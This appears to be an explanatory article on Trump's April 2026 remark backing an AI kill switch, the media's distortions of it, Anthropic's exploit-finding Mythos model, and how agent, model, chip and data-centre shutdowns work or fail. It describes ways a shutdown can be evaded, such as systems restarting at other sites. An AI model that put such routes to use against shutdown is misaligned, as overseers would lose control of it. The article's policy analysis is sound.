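# Media and public reaction to Trump's April 2026 remarks on an AI kill switch

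## What Trump was asked and what he answered

In an interview broadcast by Fox Business Network on 15 April 2026, the presenter Maria Bartiromo asked US President Donald Trump whether government should have safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI), and whether there should be "a kill switch for some of these AI agents". "There should be," Trump answered, then immediately began talking about America's lead over China. A kill switch here means any way of stopping an AI system quickly. News outlets in several countries reported the answer, and campaigners for tighter control of AI welcomed it. By July, a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was before the US House of Representatives.

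Bartiromo and Trump had recorded the interview the day before, on Tuesday 14 April, according to Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (Chiacu and Heavey, 2026). Most of it was about Iran, oil prices, taxes and the coming midterm elections, going by the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks with Maria Bartiromo on Her Fox Business Show* (2026). AI came up mainly because of banks. A week earlier the company Anthropic had announced a model so good at finding security holes that the Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks.

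### What a kill switch can stop

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, as well as answering questions. Given a flaw in a piece of software, for example, an agent can open the code, run tests, and write and try out a program that exploits the flaw, whereas a chatbot would only write about it. Each agent relies on a model, the trained system that works out each next step, and a single model can drive thousands of agents at once. The model runs on specialised chips in data centres. Someone who wants to stop an AI system can intervene at the level of the agent, the model, the chips or the data centre, and the effect depends heavily on which they choose.

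The ordinary kind of shutdown is stopping a single agent. Whoever runs the agent ends the program or revokes its passwords and permissions, which stops that one job while every other agent on the same model keeps running. A bank can do this to its own agents, but not to agents run by someone trying to break into its systems.

Stopping a model is a bigger step, because when the developer switches off the service customers use to reach it, every agent that depends on it stops, including useful ones. This works only if the developer holds the only copies. If somebody steals the model's files, or the developer has published them, other people can run the model on their own machines. The operator of a data centre can also cut the power or the network connection, but that stops everything in the building, including unrelated work, and does not affect copies elsewhere.

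A hardware off-switch is a mechanism built into AI chips that lets an authorised party stop them from running. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called control at the hardware level "entirely feasible" in *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), a statement from the day after the broadcast. He argued that AI chips already carry security features like those that let an owner shut down an iPhone remotely, and said the institute had built prototypes. Such a switch could in principle stop a stolen copy of a model if the thief ran it on chips that had the mechanism. But the manufacturer has to build it in before selling the chips, and somebody has to decide who the authorised party is.

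An access cut-off is different from a kill switch. A government or supplier stops customers from using a model that may be behaving exactly as its developer intended. The two can look the same to customers.

### Mythos and the bank chiefs

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos also combined several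 flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. Eleven outside partners joined at the launch, JPMorgan Chase the only bank among them, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 further organisations. (In October 2026 it announced that members would move into a wider programme for security professionals.)

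Reuters' *Analysis-AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic’s Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* (2026) reported security specialists' reasons for concern about banks in particular. Banks run new software on top of decades-old systems, where flaws can go unnoticed for years. Many also buy the same few products from the same vendors for taking on customers, checking identities and handling transactions, so one flaw may expose many banks at once. TJ Marlin, whose firm sells AI security to businesses, called AI-powered attacks in these conditions "potentially catastrophic at scale". This was a forecast, and none of the examples Anthropic had published concerned a bank specifically. The nearest, as Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) pointed out, was a browser flaw that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, "e.g., the victim's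 bank".

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gathered bank chiefs at the Treasury to discuss the danger. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs came, but Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not. Bloomberg broke the story, citing anonymous sources, and Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then confirmed the meeting on Fox News. His account, quoted in Reuters' *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), was calmer than the headlines. He said the bankers "were in town for meetings that day" and Bessent brought them over. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on Mythos before its release.

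Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's own announcement, however, said the company first wanted to develop safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and mentioned the government only as a party to "ongoing discussions". If Hassett was right, officials had an informal say over whether the public could use a model several days before Bartiromo brought up a kill switch.

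Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was systemic risk, meaning trouble that spreads from one institution through the whole financial system. They wanted to distinguish this concern from the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. Regulators class every bank at the meeting as systemically important. In June, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) added that financial institutions had warned of a threat to the Federal Reserve's own payment systems. One of these, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives lack the capacity to replace it.

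The weaknesses that large banks found with Mythos were less spectacular, but fixing them took a great deal of work. People familiar with the findings described several hundred to thousands of weaknesses, ranked low to moderate, in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). The model was particularly good at chaining minor weaknesses into a serious one. Banks were fixing in days what they might previously have left for weeks, and some expected to take systems offline more often to do it.

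Mythos soon lost its lead. In April, according to figures quoted by the Future of Life Institute, it had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, estimated would take people 20 hours. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, had broken into a hardened network that had no deliberately planted way in. It succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. These results came from the tests behind the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

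### The exchange, in order

Bartiromo first raised AI by saying that China wanted to beat the United States at everything "from space to AI". She said she wanted to ask about AI, but Trump interrupted to say that America was leading "because of me", since he was letting AI companies build their own power plants. The conversation then moved to the economy, the war with Iran, NATO and Italy before they had discussed AI safety.

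She then tried again. She described what she called an emergency meeting, which Bessent and Powell had called, and the fear that "bad actors" would use "the anthropic model" to break into banks faster than the banks could respond. She asked whether Trump saw a systemic threat. "Not systemic, we'll work it out," he said. He said AI was bringing billions and trillions of dollars into the country and would help cure diseases, and he acknowledged that "we have to be careful with it".

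Trump then digressed to Powell. He called Bessent "great" and Powell "a disaster", and said Powell had let the renovation of the Federal Reserve's buildings run past $3 billion and should be lowering interest rates. Bartiromo asked whether the Senate would confirm Kevin Warsh to succeed Powell, and whether Trump would end the criminal investigation of Powell, because Senator Thom Tillis was blocking the vote over it. Trump would not end it, and said he would fire Powell if Powell did not leave on time. When Bartiromo tried to return to "the AI thing", Trump kept talking about Tillis.

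She finally returned to the subject "to close the loop", asking whether, in a worst-case scenario, AI could be the kind of technology that undermines confidence in the banking system. Trump answered, "Yeah, probably," but added that it could also be the kind that "allows greatness in the banking system" and makes banks safer.

This is hard to reconcile with his earlier answer, "Not systemic", because a loss of confidence is a classic way for trouble at one bank to spread to the rest. The most charitable explanation is that the question had changed. Bartiromo first asked what he made of the threat as it stood, and later asked him to imagine the worst. Or he may just have been agreeable the second time. He gave no sign of having a view about this particular model. He never mentioned Anthropic, and neither of them named Mythos.

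Her next turn held two questions. "So, should government have some safeguards?" she asked, and went straight on to the kill switch "for some of these AI agents". Trump's whole reply runs to about seventy words, and the answer takes up three of them:

> There should be but let me say we're leading in AI.

In the rest of his answer, Trump said the US was ahead of China "by a lot", described plants "that nobody ever imagined before", called AI bigger than the internet, and said it could do good for banking. He conceded in one sentence that "there are always difficulties" at such a stage. Bartiromo moved on to the midterms without asking what sort of switch he had in mind.

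### Two questions and one reply

Trump's reply, "There should be", fits the second question, "Should there be a kill switch?", better than the first. "Should government have some safeguards?" would more naturally get "yes" or "it should". But people do not choose their words that carefully in conversation, and he may well have been agreeing with both.

Only the first question mentioned government. If Trump was answering the second, he agreed that a kill switch should exist but did not say who should control it. If he was answering the first, he backed unspecified government safeguards but not a kill switch. His answer endorses a government kill switch only if the two questions are combined, as they were in Chiacu and Heavey's condensed version. Bartiromo may have meant them that way, and it is reasonable to guess that Trump understood them that way, but he did not explicitly call for a government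 kill switch.

It is also unclear which agents the switch was for. The danger she had described was criminals using AI to break into banks, and a criminal would control any switch on his own agent. Countering that threat would require stopping the model behind the agent or the chips it runs on. A bank could easily put a switch on its own agents, but nobody in the interview had suggested that those were the problem. Anthropic was already deciding who could use Mythos. "There should be" could therefore equally mean an arrangement that any company can make on its own or a federal power to shut down privately owned computers. Trump named no mechanism, no authority to operate it and no law to require it.

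Trump accepted someone else's phrase, "kill switch", and moved on within the same sentence. He neither raised the idea nor pressed it, so he did not call for a kill switch in the usual sense. He did make demands elsewhere in the interview. He said Britain has "got to stop with the windmills" and open up the North Sea, and in an answer about hackers he said Powell "should be lowering interest rates".

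Still, Trump had just rejected another premise with "Not systemic", and he accepted this one without conditions. He said on television that a kill switch should exist, which is a position, however thin. "Agreed" describes it accurately, and "support", the Future of Life Institute's word, is defensible as long as nobody bases a policy on it, but "call" is too strong.

### What he had said and done before

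Trump had come much closer to such a call in February 2024, when he was out of office and speaking to the same interviewer. He told Bartiromo that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" because "there's no real solution", The Washington Times (2024) reported. He seems to have brought the subject up himself, while talking about the dangers of a digital currency. "Something has to be done about this," he said, and fast. His example was a faked video in which he appeared to endorse a product, and he complained that even experts could not tell such fakes from the truth. He did not mention agents that act on their own, and stopping an AI system would do little about a forged advertisement already in circulation.

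In office, his stated priority was to remove restraints on AI. On 11 December 2025 he signed the White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which declares that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He told the Attorney General to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws, and he directed officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration found onerous. He also wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard to replace the state laws. Its listed aims included protecting children, respecting copyright and preventing censorship, but not the ability to shut down a dangerous system.

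The December order and the April remark do not strictly contradict each other, because the order targeted the states and Congress could still write a shutdown requirement into a single national law. But a rule that made every developer build a switch and gave an official the power to use it would be hard to describe as minimally burdensome. Nothing in the interview suggests that Trump had thought about this conflict. Later in the spring, he issued an executive order on advanced models that set up a review process, which Mueller reported was voluntary.

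## How news outlets reported the remark on 15 and 16 April

Trump's two short replies, "Yeah, probably" and "There should be", can barely be understood without Bartiromo's questions. Outlets mostly quoted the replies correctly but paraphrased the questions, and the paraphrases changed as outlets rewrote one another's reports. By 16 April an Indian business magazine was reporting that Trump had vouched for AI in banking, based on a quotation in which he admitted that AI might damage confidence in banks.

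### The Reuters report

The main source for the coverage was a report by Reuters, a news agency whose text other outlets buy and can reprint or rewrite. Chiacu and Heavey wrote only about 160 words, mostly about banks. They wrote in the headline that Trump backed safeguards "in banking system", although Bartiromo's question about safeguards did not mention banks. They mentioned the kill switch only in one sentence, in the third paragraph.

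That sentence merged her two questions into one, about whether government should have "some safeguards on AI technology - a 'kill switch,'". The dashes make the switch an explanation of the safeguards. This is a reasonable guess at what she meant, and a wire reporter has to compress, but it gives the government control of the switch, and she had not said who should control it.

Her switch "for some of these AI agents" also became a switch for "AI technology", which sounds like a power over a whole industry.

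Chiacu and Heavey did not name Bartiromo either, except in the title of her programme, "Mornings with Maria". They introduced her questions with "Asked if" and "On whether", which is routine in a short agency story. But they put "kill switch" in quotation marks without saying who used the phrase, and they quoted only Trump, so a reader could easily think it was his.

Reuters ended the second quotation at "There should be", with a full stop. In the transcript that Senate Democrats published, the sentence continues with "but let me say we're leading in AI", and Trump then turns to the lead over China. The cut is defensible, because the rest of the answer has nothing to do with safeguards. Reuters also conveyed Trump's enthusiasm by including in its opening paragraph his belief that AI could make banks better and safer. But the missing words were the best evidence of how little attention he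 gave the idea, and without them readers could take "There should be" for a considered position.

Reuters' cuts made Trump sound more worried about banking than he had been. The agency left out that Bartiromo had asked him to imagine "a worst-case scenario", and that he had earlier said the threat was "not systemic". Its summary, that he "acknowledged the risks", is still fair, because he told Bartiromo twice in a row that "we have to be careful with it".

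The transcript has a comma after "Yeah, probably", so the admission and the praise of AI that follows it form one sentence. Reuters put a full stop there and began a new sentence with "But". Either version is legitimate, since speech has no punctuation, but the change may have mattered later because it made "Yeah, probably" a complete quotation that another writer could attach to a different question.

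### Reprints, and the lack of American reporting

The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, printed the Reuters report in full under the agency's headline, with a Reuters photograph of Trump getting off Air Force One three days before the broadcast. It added only an invitation to follow the paper on WhatsApp and quoted no Malaysian bank or regulator. The website of 93.5 The Lloyd, an American radio station, also carried Chiacu and Heavey's report word for word. A site called ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle ran the opening paragraphs under Reuters' Washington dateline.

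These copies are evidence of how widely the remark circulated, but they do not corroborate it, because all three sites carried the same Reuters account by the same two reporters. Reuters left out the AI agents and the turn to China, so a reader could not have learned of either by comparing the reprints.

Searches found no original report of the remark from either day by a major American newspaper or broadcaster. If there really was little coverage, the reason may be that the rest of the interview gave editors bigger news. Trump said that the war with Iran was "very close to over" and threatened to fire Powell. He also said that China's president, Xi Jinping, had written to him to deny arming Iran, and that relations with Italy's prime minister were no longer what they had been. The question about a kill switch, which he answered with "There should be", came late in the conversation, between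 discussion of Powell and the midterms.

### How the rewritten versions compare

Other outlets reported the story in their own words. The Indian magazine Business Today published *AI makes banking “better, safer and more secure”* (2026) on 16 April. Teluguz's *Donald Trump Flags AI Risks in Banking, Backs Safeguards* gives much the same account. The page is undated and in English, though the site's name suggests an audience of Telugu speakers in southern India. Adeyemi's *Anthropic Mythos*, on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, combined the remark with news about cryptocurrency exchanges.

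| Source | Banking question and answer | Safeguards question and answer | What the switch would stop | China and growth kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript (Senate Democrats) | In a worst case, could AI undermine confidence in the banking system? "Yeah, probably" | Should government have some safeguards? Should there be a kill switch? "There should be" | "some of these AI agents" | Yes |
| Reuters (Chiacu and Heavey) | Could AI undermine confidence in the banking system? "Yeah, probably" | Should government have some safeguards, a "kill switch"? "There should be" | AI technology | No |
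| Business Today | Could AI be trusted for the banking system? "Yeah, probably" | No question given. Trump "supported the idea" that governments should be able to control or shut down AI | AI in general, "if needed" | No |
| Teluguz | No question given. AI "could likely be trusted in banking" | No question given. Trump "emphasized" that governments should keep the ability to shut AI down | AI systems that pose a threat or that people misuse | No |
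| CoinGape (Adeyemi) | Could AI undermine confidence in the banking system? This "could probably happen" | Trump "agreed" that government should have safeguards, "possibly" a kill switch | AI technology | No |

None of the rewritten versions mentions the agents or China, as one would expect if the writers worked from Reuters rather than the broadcast. Business Today credits "Fox Business Network (via Reuters)". Adeyemi credits only Fox, but he writes of "safeguards on AI technology". The words "on AI technology" come from Reuters' paraphrase, since Bartiromo said only "some safeguards". The long quotation about "greatness in the banking system" has invisible spacing characters at the same two points on CoinGape and Business Today, which suggests that both writers copied it from the same web page.

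The writers also disagreed about how the switch related to the safeguards. Reuters treated the switch as the safeguard, while Adeyemi treated it as one form that safeguards might take. The Future of Life Institute said in its statement of 16 April that Trump had answered a question about whether AI needs "safeguards or a 'kill switch'". The "or" separates the two questions put to Trump more clearly than the other accounts do, but the statement leaves out the word "government".

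### Business Today's mistake

Business Today reported, in both its subheading and its text, that Trump said "Yeah, probably" when asked whether AI could be trusted for the banking system. Bartiromo had asked whether AI could undermine confidence in that system, so the report turned his acknowledgement of a danger into an endorsement of the technology.

The magazine's paraphrase wrongly replaced confidence in the banking system with trust in AI. Confidence in the banking system is the belief of customers and markets that banks are sound and that money in them is safe, whereas trust in AI is a judgement about whether a tool works properly. The paraphrase also dropped the word "undermine", which had made "yes" the worrying answer.

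The next sentence in Business Today's article still uses the original's "But he also added" to introduce the quotation about AI making banks better, safer and more secure. The "but" makes sense in Reuters' version, where Trump concedes a risk and then names a benefit. In Business Today's version, he has just said that AI can probably be trusted, so the benefit doesn't contrast with anything. A careful reader could have noticed the problem without seeing the transcript.

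Business Today accurately reported in its opening sentence that Trump talked about the risk of AI to the banking system. Later in the article, it wrote that "concerns also persist" about AI "undermining the very systems it is meant to secure", but did not attribute those concerns to anyone. They are close to the premise of Bartiromo's question, which Trump had agreed with.

A photograph caption may show how the mistake happened. It describes Trump as accepting the need for safeguards on "using AI in banking". Bartiromo had been talking about criminals who use AI to break into banks, but a writer who thought she meant banks adopting AI would naturally ask whether the banks could trust it. Reuters' headline, which put the safeguards "in banking system", can be read the same way. This explanation is a guess, but it doesn't assume that anyone meant to flatter Trump or the AI industry. The accurate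 opening sentence and the credit to Reuters also suggest carelessness.

Business Today's headline reported Trump as saying that AI "makes" banking better, but he had said only that it "could" be the kind of technology that does. Someone who read only the headline and subheading would have seen two endorsements and no mention of risk.

Business Today presented Mythos primarily as a defensive tool, calling it a "cybersecurity model" able to detect threats and flaws, though it also mentioned fears of misuse and the limited release. Reuters, by contrast, had opened its account of the model with the warning that it could "supercharge complex cyberattacks". More than half of the Business Today article was about AI companies rather than Trump. It covered Anthropic's talks with the administration and the launch of GPT 5.4 Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model for security professionals.

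Business Today did not use the term "kill switch". It wrote that Trump wanted governments to be able to "control or shut down AI" when necessary to prevent danger or abuse. This is clearer to a general reader than "kill switch", which Reuters did not explain, but it goes beyond what Trump said. He did not mention control short of a shutdown or say when anyone should use such a power. The magazine also added the plural "governments", which makes an answer about American policy sound like a principle for every country.

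Teluguz repeated the central error and went further. Its page cites only the Fox interview, but it was probably a rewrite of the Business Today article, because it makes the same points in nearly the same order and also ends by mentioning GPT 5.4 Cyber. However, Teluguz also reported that Trump predicted "more efficient" banking, which he did say in the interview but Business Today had not reported. The match with the interview may be a coincidence, since the phrase is very common in writing about technology.

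Outlets reported Trump's three words in increasingly strong terms. Reuters quoted them, and Business Today presented them as support for an idea. Teluguz wrote that Trump "emphasized" that governments should "retain" a power to shut AI systems down, which implied they already had one. It did not quote him, so its readers could not check the paraphrase against his words, and it ended by praising his "balanced stance".

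### The cryptocurrency press

Adeyemi accurately reported that Trump, when asked whether AI could undermine confidence in banks, said it probably could. He also accurately used "agreed" to describe Trump's other answer, since the word implies that someone else had made the suggestion.

CoinGape reported in its headline that Trump "Backs AI 'Kill Switch'", but in the summary at the top of the article it reported that he agreed to safeguards, "possibly a kill switch". The text was more cautious than the headline and closer to what Trump had said. Reuters had put safeguards in its headline and the kill switch in the third paragraph.

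In CoinGape, Adeyemi cited a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that the large exchanges Coinbase and Binance wanted access to Mythos to strengthen their security. Coinbase's head of security, Philip Martin, said that the company was in close contact with Anthropic and expected the technology to "accelerate digital threats as well as defense". Adeyemi also cited a Bloomberg report that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had joined JPMorgan Chase in testing the model internally.

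The headline uses "as" to join Trump's support for a switch with cryptocurrency firms' efforts to gain access, but the article connects the two stories only through Mythos. The exchanges were not responding to Trump, and they wanted to make more use of a powerful model rather than find a way to stop one. Adeyemi did not ask how a government switch would affect a company that had come to rely on the model for its defences, although his material raised the question.

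BitcoinEthereumNews' *Trump Backs AI ‘Kill Switch’ as Crypto Firms Seek Access* then repeated CoinGape's text under a slightly longer headline, and the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted that version on its own site without Adeyemi's name. Below the text, MEXC showed the current price of a digital token called OFFICIAL TRUMP, which it presented as a "Market Opportunity". In a disclaimer, MEXC declined to guarantee the text's accuracy. The copying did little harm in this case, because the text reported the banking answer correctly.

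A machine-written summary also introduced errors. PulseAugur, a site that publishes such summaries of AI news, used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, to summarize the Future of Life Institute's statement. The site's note on why the item mattered described it as a statement "from a former US President" that refers to a specific advanced model. Trump was in office, the statement came from the institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, and Trump had not mentioned any particular model. The summary listed the institute's page as its only source, without the interview or Reuters' report that could have corrected it.

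### Indian interest and coverage in other languages

Searches in Tamil and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, found no reports of the remark. Outlets such as BBC Tamil and Kantipur were not checked individually, so reports in those languages may exist.

Indian interest in the subject had more to do with Mythos than with Trump. Later in April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and the information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, met representatives of banks operating in India to discuss the model. Paul (2026), in *India raises concerns on threats posed by Anthropic's Mythos*, reported the meeting on 24 April for Inshorts, an Indian app that condenses news stories. British officials had held a similar meeting with banks after the American one. Business Today's article came out eight days before Paul's summary, so the Indian meeting cannot have prompted it, but it was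 published for readers in a country whose banks faced the same problem.

Sitharaman took the threat more seriously than Trump, calling it "unprecedented" where he had said "Not systemic, we'll work it out". She advised the banks to set up an institutional mechanism to respond to such threats. Paul did not mention a kill switch in his summary. Indian officials could prepare their banks for an attack but could not switch off Mythos at its source, because an American company had built and controlled it. By June, some in India were more worried that Americans would cut off India's access to the model.

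## UNILAD Tech's claim of immediate global damage

UNILAD Tech, a British technology and entertainment site, described a switch with a wider reach than any of the banking or cryptocurrency outlets had. In a headline on 16 April, it wrote of a switch that would "rid the world of AI" and warned of "immediate" damage around the globe. In the subheading, it described the switch as covering all AI in the USA. Bartiromo had asked only about "some of these AI agents".

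No American official could rid the world of AI, because nobody has a way to stop Chinese companies' models or downloaded copies of published models. Congress could at least pass a law covering AI in the United States.

The headline puts "immediate" in quotation marks, but the article doesn't attribute the word to anyone. Readers normally take quotation marks to mean that somebody said the word, so in a story about Trump they could easily suppose that the warning came from him or from an expert. Headline writers sometimes use the marks only to avoid endorsing a claim, which may be what happened here.

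### Gemini as the source

UNILAD Tech got its predictions by asking Gemini, Google's chatbot, what would happen if AI vanished. According to the article, fraud would go undetected, markets would crash, cyber defences would weaken, rival countries would gain an advantage, and hospitals and logistics would be harmed. The site also cites one of its own earlier articles, which searches did not find.

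A chatbot can answer almost any hypothetical question fluently, because it composes the answer from patterns in its training text. That makes it a reasonable way to collect things people worry about. But Gemini had no inventory of which hospitals or banks rely on which systems, and without one nobody can estimate how much damage a shutdown would do or how fast.

The question was a bigger problem than the choice of source. "Vanished" implies that every AI system stops everywhere at once, with no warning and no replacement. Asking the same question about spreadsheets would also produce an alarming answer. PulseAugur's summary, also written by a Gemini model, got its facts wrong. This answer may be sensible, but it concerns an event that neither Bartiromo nor Trump had brought up.

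### Which systems would stop

The predictions about fraud and markets depend on using "AI" for both recent agents built on language models and older kinds of software. Banks have used fraud-detection software for decades, typically to score each card payment by how unusual it looks for that customer. Trading firms have long used algorithms that split large orders into small ones and choose where to send them. Some of this software learns from data and so counts as AI, while some only follows fixed rules. Most of it does not need a language model, so it would keep working if Anthropic switched off Mythos or a bank stopped all its agents.

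Fraud would therefore go undetected only if the switch shut down the scoring software. A bank that stopped an agent used to investigate suspicious payments would have a backlog for its staff but would not collapse.

However, a badly drafted law could also cover the older software. A British proposal of June 2026, described below, defined an AI system as one that can infer from its input how to generate "predictions", "recommendations" or "decisions", among other things. Because a fraud score is a prediction, legislators who had only agents in mind could end up giving a minister power over fraud detection too. This is a practical reason to object when a journalist changes "some of these AI agents" to "AI".

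The prediction about cyber defence is better founded. Banks were using Mythos to find holes in their own systems. If Anthropic had switched it off, they would have lost that help, while criminals using another model would have kept theirs. But the harm would have been gradual, because the holes already repaired would have stayed repaired and the banks would still have had their security staff and older defences.

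Whether rivals would gain from a shutdown depends on how much AI is halted and for how long. China would gain nothing if an American bank halted one AI agent for an afternoon, but it might gain a good deal if every leading American model were halted for a long time. Trump mentioned the lead over China right after the kill switch, so he may have had a similar worry, but he did not connect the two.

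Hospitals and logistics firms depend mostly on ordinary computing, such as patient records, test results, bookings and stock lists. Stopping an AI agent would not affect these systems, but shutting down the computers they run on would. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs laboratory services for London hospitals, with ransomware, which locks a victim's systems until the victim pays. The attack disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million, according to figures that the Labour MP Alex Sobel gave the House of Commons, recorded in Hansard (2026). Sobel used the figures to argue for an AI kill switch, but they also give a fair indication of what could happen to patients if somebody shut down a data centre that hospitals relied on.

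### Kill functions in trading, and the Knight Capital failure

Trading firms already have kill functions, so the prediction of market crashes is easier to test. Since January 2018, the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", which means they must be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they are connected to. They must also be able to identify which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so that they can stop one source without stopping the others. The function does not undo completed trades.

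American rules put more weight on blocking bad orders before they reach the market. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. These controls work automatically, without anyone having to press a button. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

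Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lacked adequate limits on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the official account. Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that notified Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. In July 2012 Knight added a new function to SMARS and activated it with the same signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers.

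When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the signal started Power Peg, which kept sending out small orders because it could no longer register that the original orders were complete. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and it eventually lost more than $460 million, an average of roughly $10 million for each of the 45 minutes.

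Knight had several chances to stop the failure. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed a large, unexplained buildup of shares in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS, the program that failed, although it had automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

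The staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, but the same signal then started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule, and criticised Knight for lacking written procedures to guide employees in such an incident.

In this case the immediate damage came from the lack of a working switch. If Knight had been able to halt SMARS in the first minute, it would have interrupted its own customers' orders, while other brokers carried on trading. SMARS handled only about 1% of trading in listed US shares, or slightly more. Stopping every trading program in the country at once would leave so few buyers and sellers that prices could swing violently. The market crash Gemini described is plausible if a switch did that, but the switch would have to cover up to about a hundred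 times as much trading as SMARS handled.

Knight is still a warning that a switch isn't enough. People also have to know when to use it and what will happen next, and at many banks they apparently don't. In a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a business information company, 72% of US bankers said their institutions were least prepared either on kill-switch procedures for AI models or on reporting AI failures to regulators. Meghji repeats the figure in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, but it combines both answers, so it doesn't show how many bankers meant kill-switch procedures.

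The Reserve Bank of India has addressed the worry behind the UNILAD Tech article more directly. In draft guidance of 24 June 2026, it proposed that financial institutions have ways to override, suspend or deactivate AI models, including kill switches. It also proposed that they plan how to operate without a model, for instance by having staff take over or using a substitute. Indusface, which sells security software, approves of combining these measures in *An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control*. A bank with a tested fallback could switch off its fraud-detection model and still check payments, though probably more slowly.

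### Shutting down a whole data centre

Shutting down a data centre could do immediate damage, though not worldwide. British MPs proposed such a power about seven weeks after Trump's interview, in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel led the amendment, and 11 other MPs from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents sponsored it. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* said near the top that the government would hold the switch and that it would close data centres hosting AI. UNILAD Tech gave no such details about Trump's switch, and Trump had supplied none.

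The full text is in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). It would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State power to order a data centre, or an AI system it runs, to be shut down in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" covered large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security and severe harm to human life on a large scale. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days.

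Sobel called the proposal proportionate, and the threshold was high. But the text did not require the minister to try stopping the AI system before closing the building. It also provided for incident reports and preventive measures before a data centre could reopen. Those conditions make sense for the dangerous system, but a hospital or trading firm with computers in the same building could have had to wait too.

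Sobel also told MPs that any operator who received an order could apply to the High Court immediately. The text limited this right to cases in which the government stepped in because it believed an operator had broken the rules or was about to. An operator who obeyed would presumably have had to rely on ordinary judicial review. The court could order compensation when an operator or provider applied, but the text did not mention the other customers whose services had stopped.

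A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an analysis for the financial technology industry, says those customers' trading systems, settlement (the exchange of shares and money after a trade), risk calculations, market data and compliance records may all depend on the same infrastructure as the AI system. Closing the data centre could interrupt them all. The risk is greater because a few companies provide so much of the computing. Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70% to 80% of the British public cloud market, according to competition authority figures quoted by the Labour MP Chi Onwurah and recorded in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

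A shutdown could do all this harm and still fail to stop the AI. Financial firms spread important systems across several sites so that if one fails, another takes over. A-Team Insight points out that an AI system built this way might restart elsewhere in the firm's network, possibly abroad. An agent may also have started tasks in other programs before its model goes offline, and those tasks can continue. The power would be most useful against a system that ran only in one building in Britain.

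Good security practice makes this harder, because a system built to keep running after losing a data centre in war will also keep running if a minister orders one closed. Later in the same debate, a Conservative speaker cited Iran's apparent targeting of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain earlier in the year, and urged companies to keep essential systems running even under attack.

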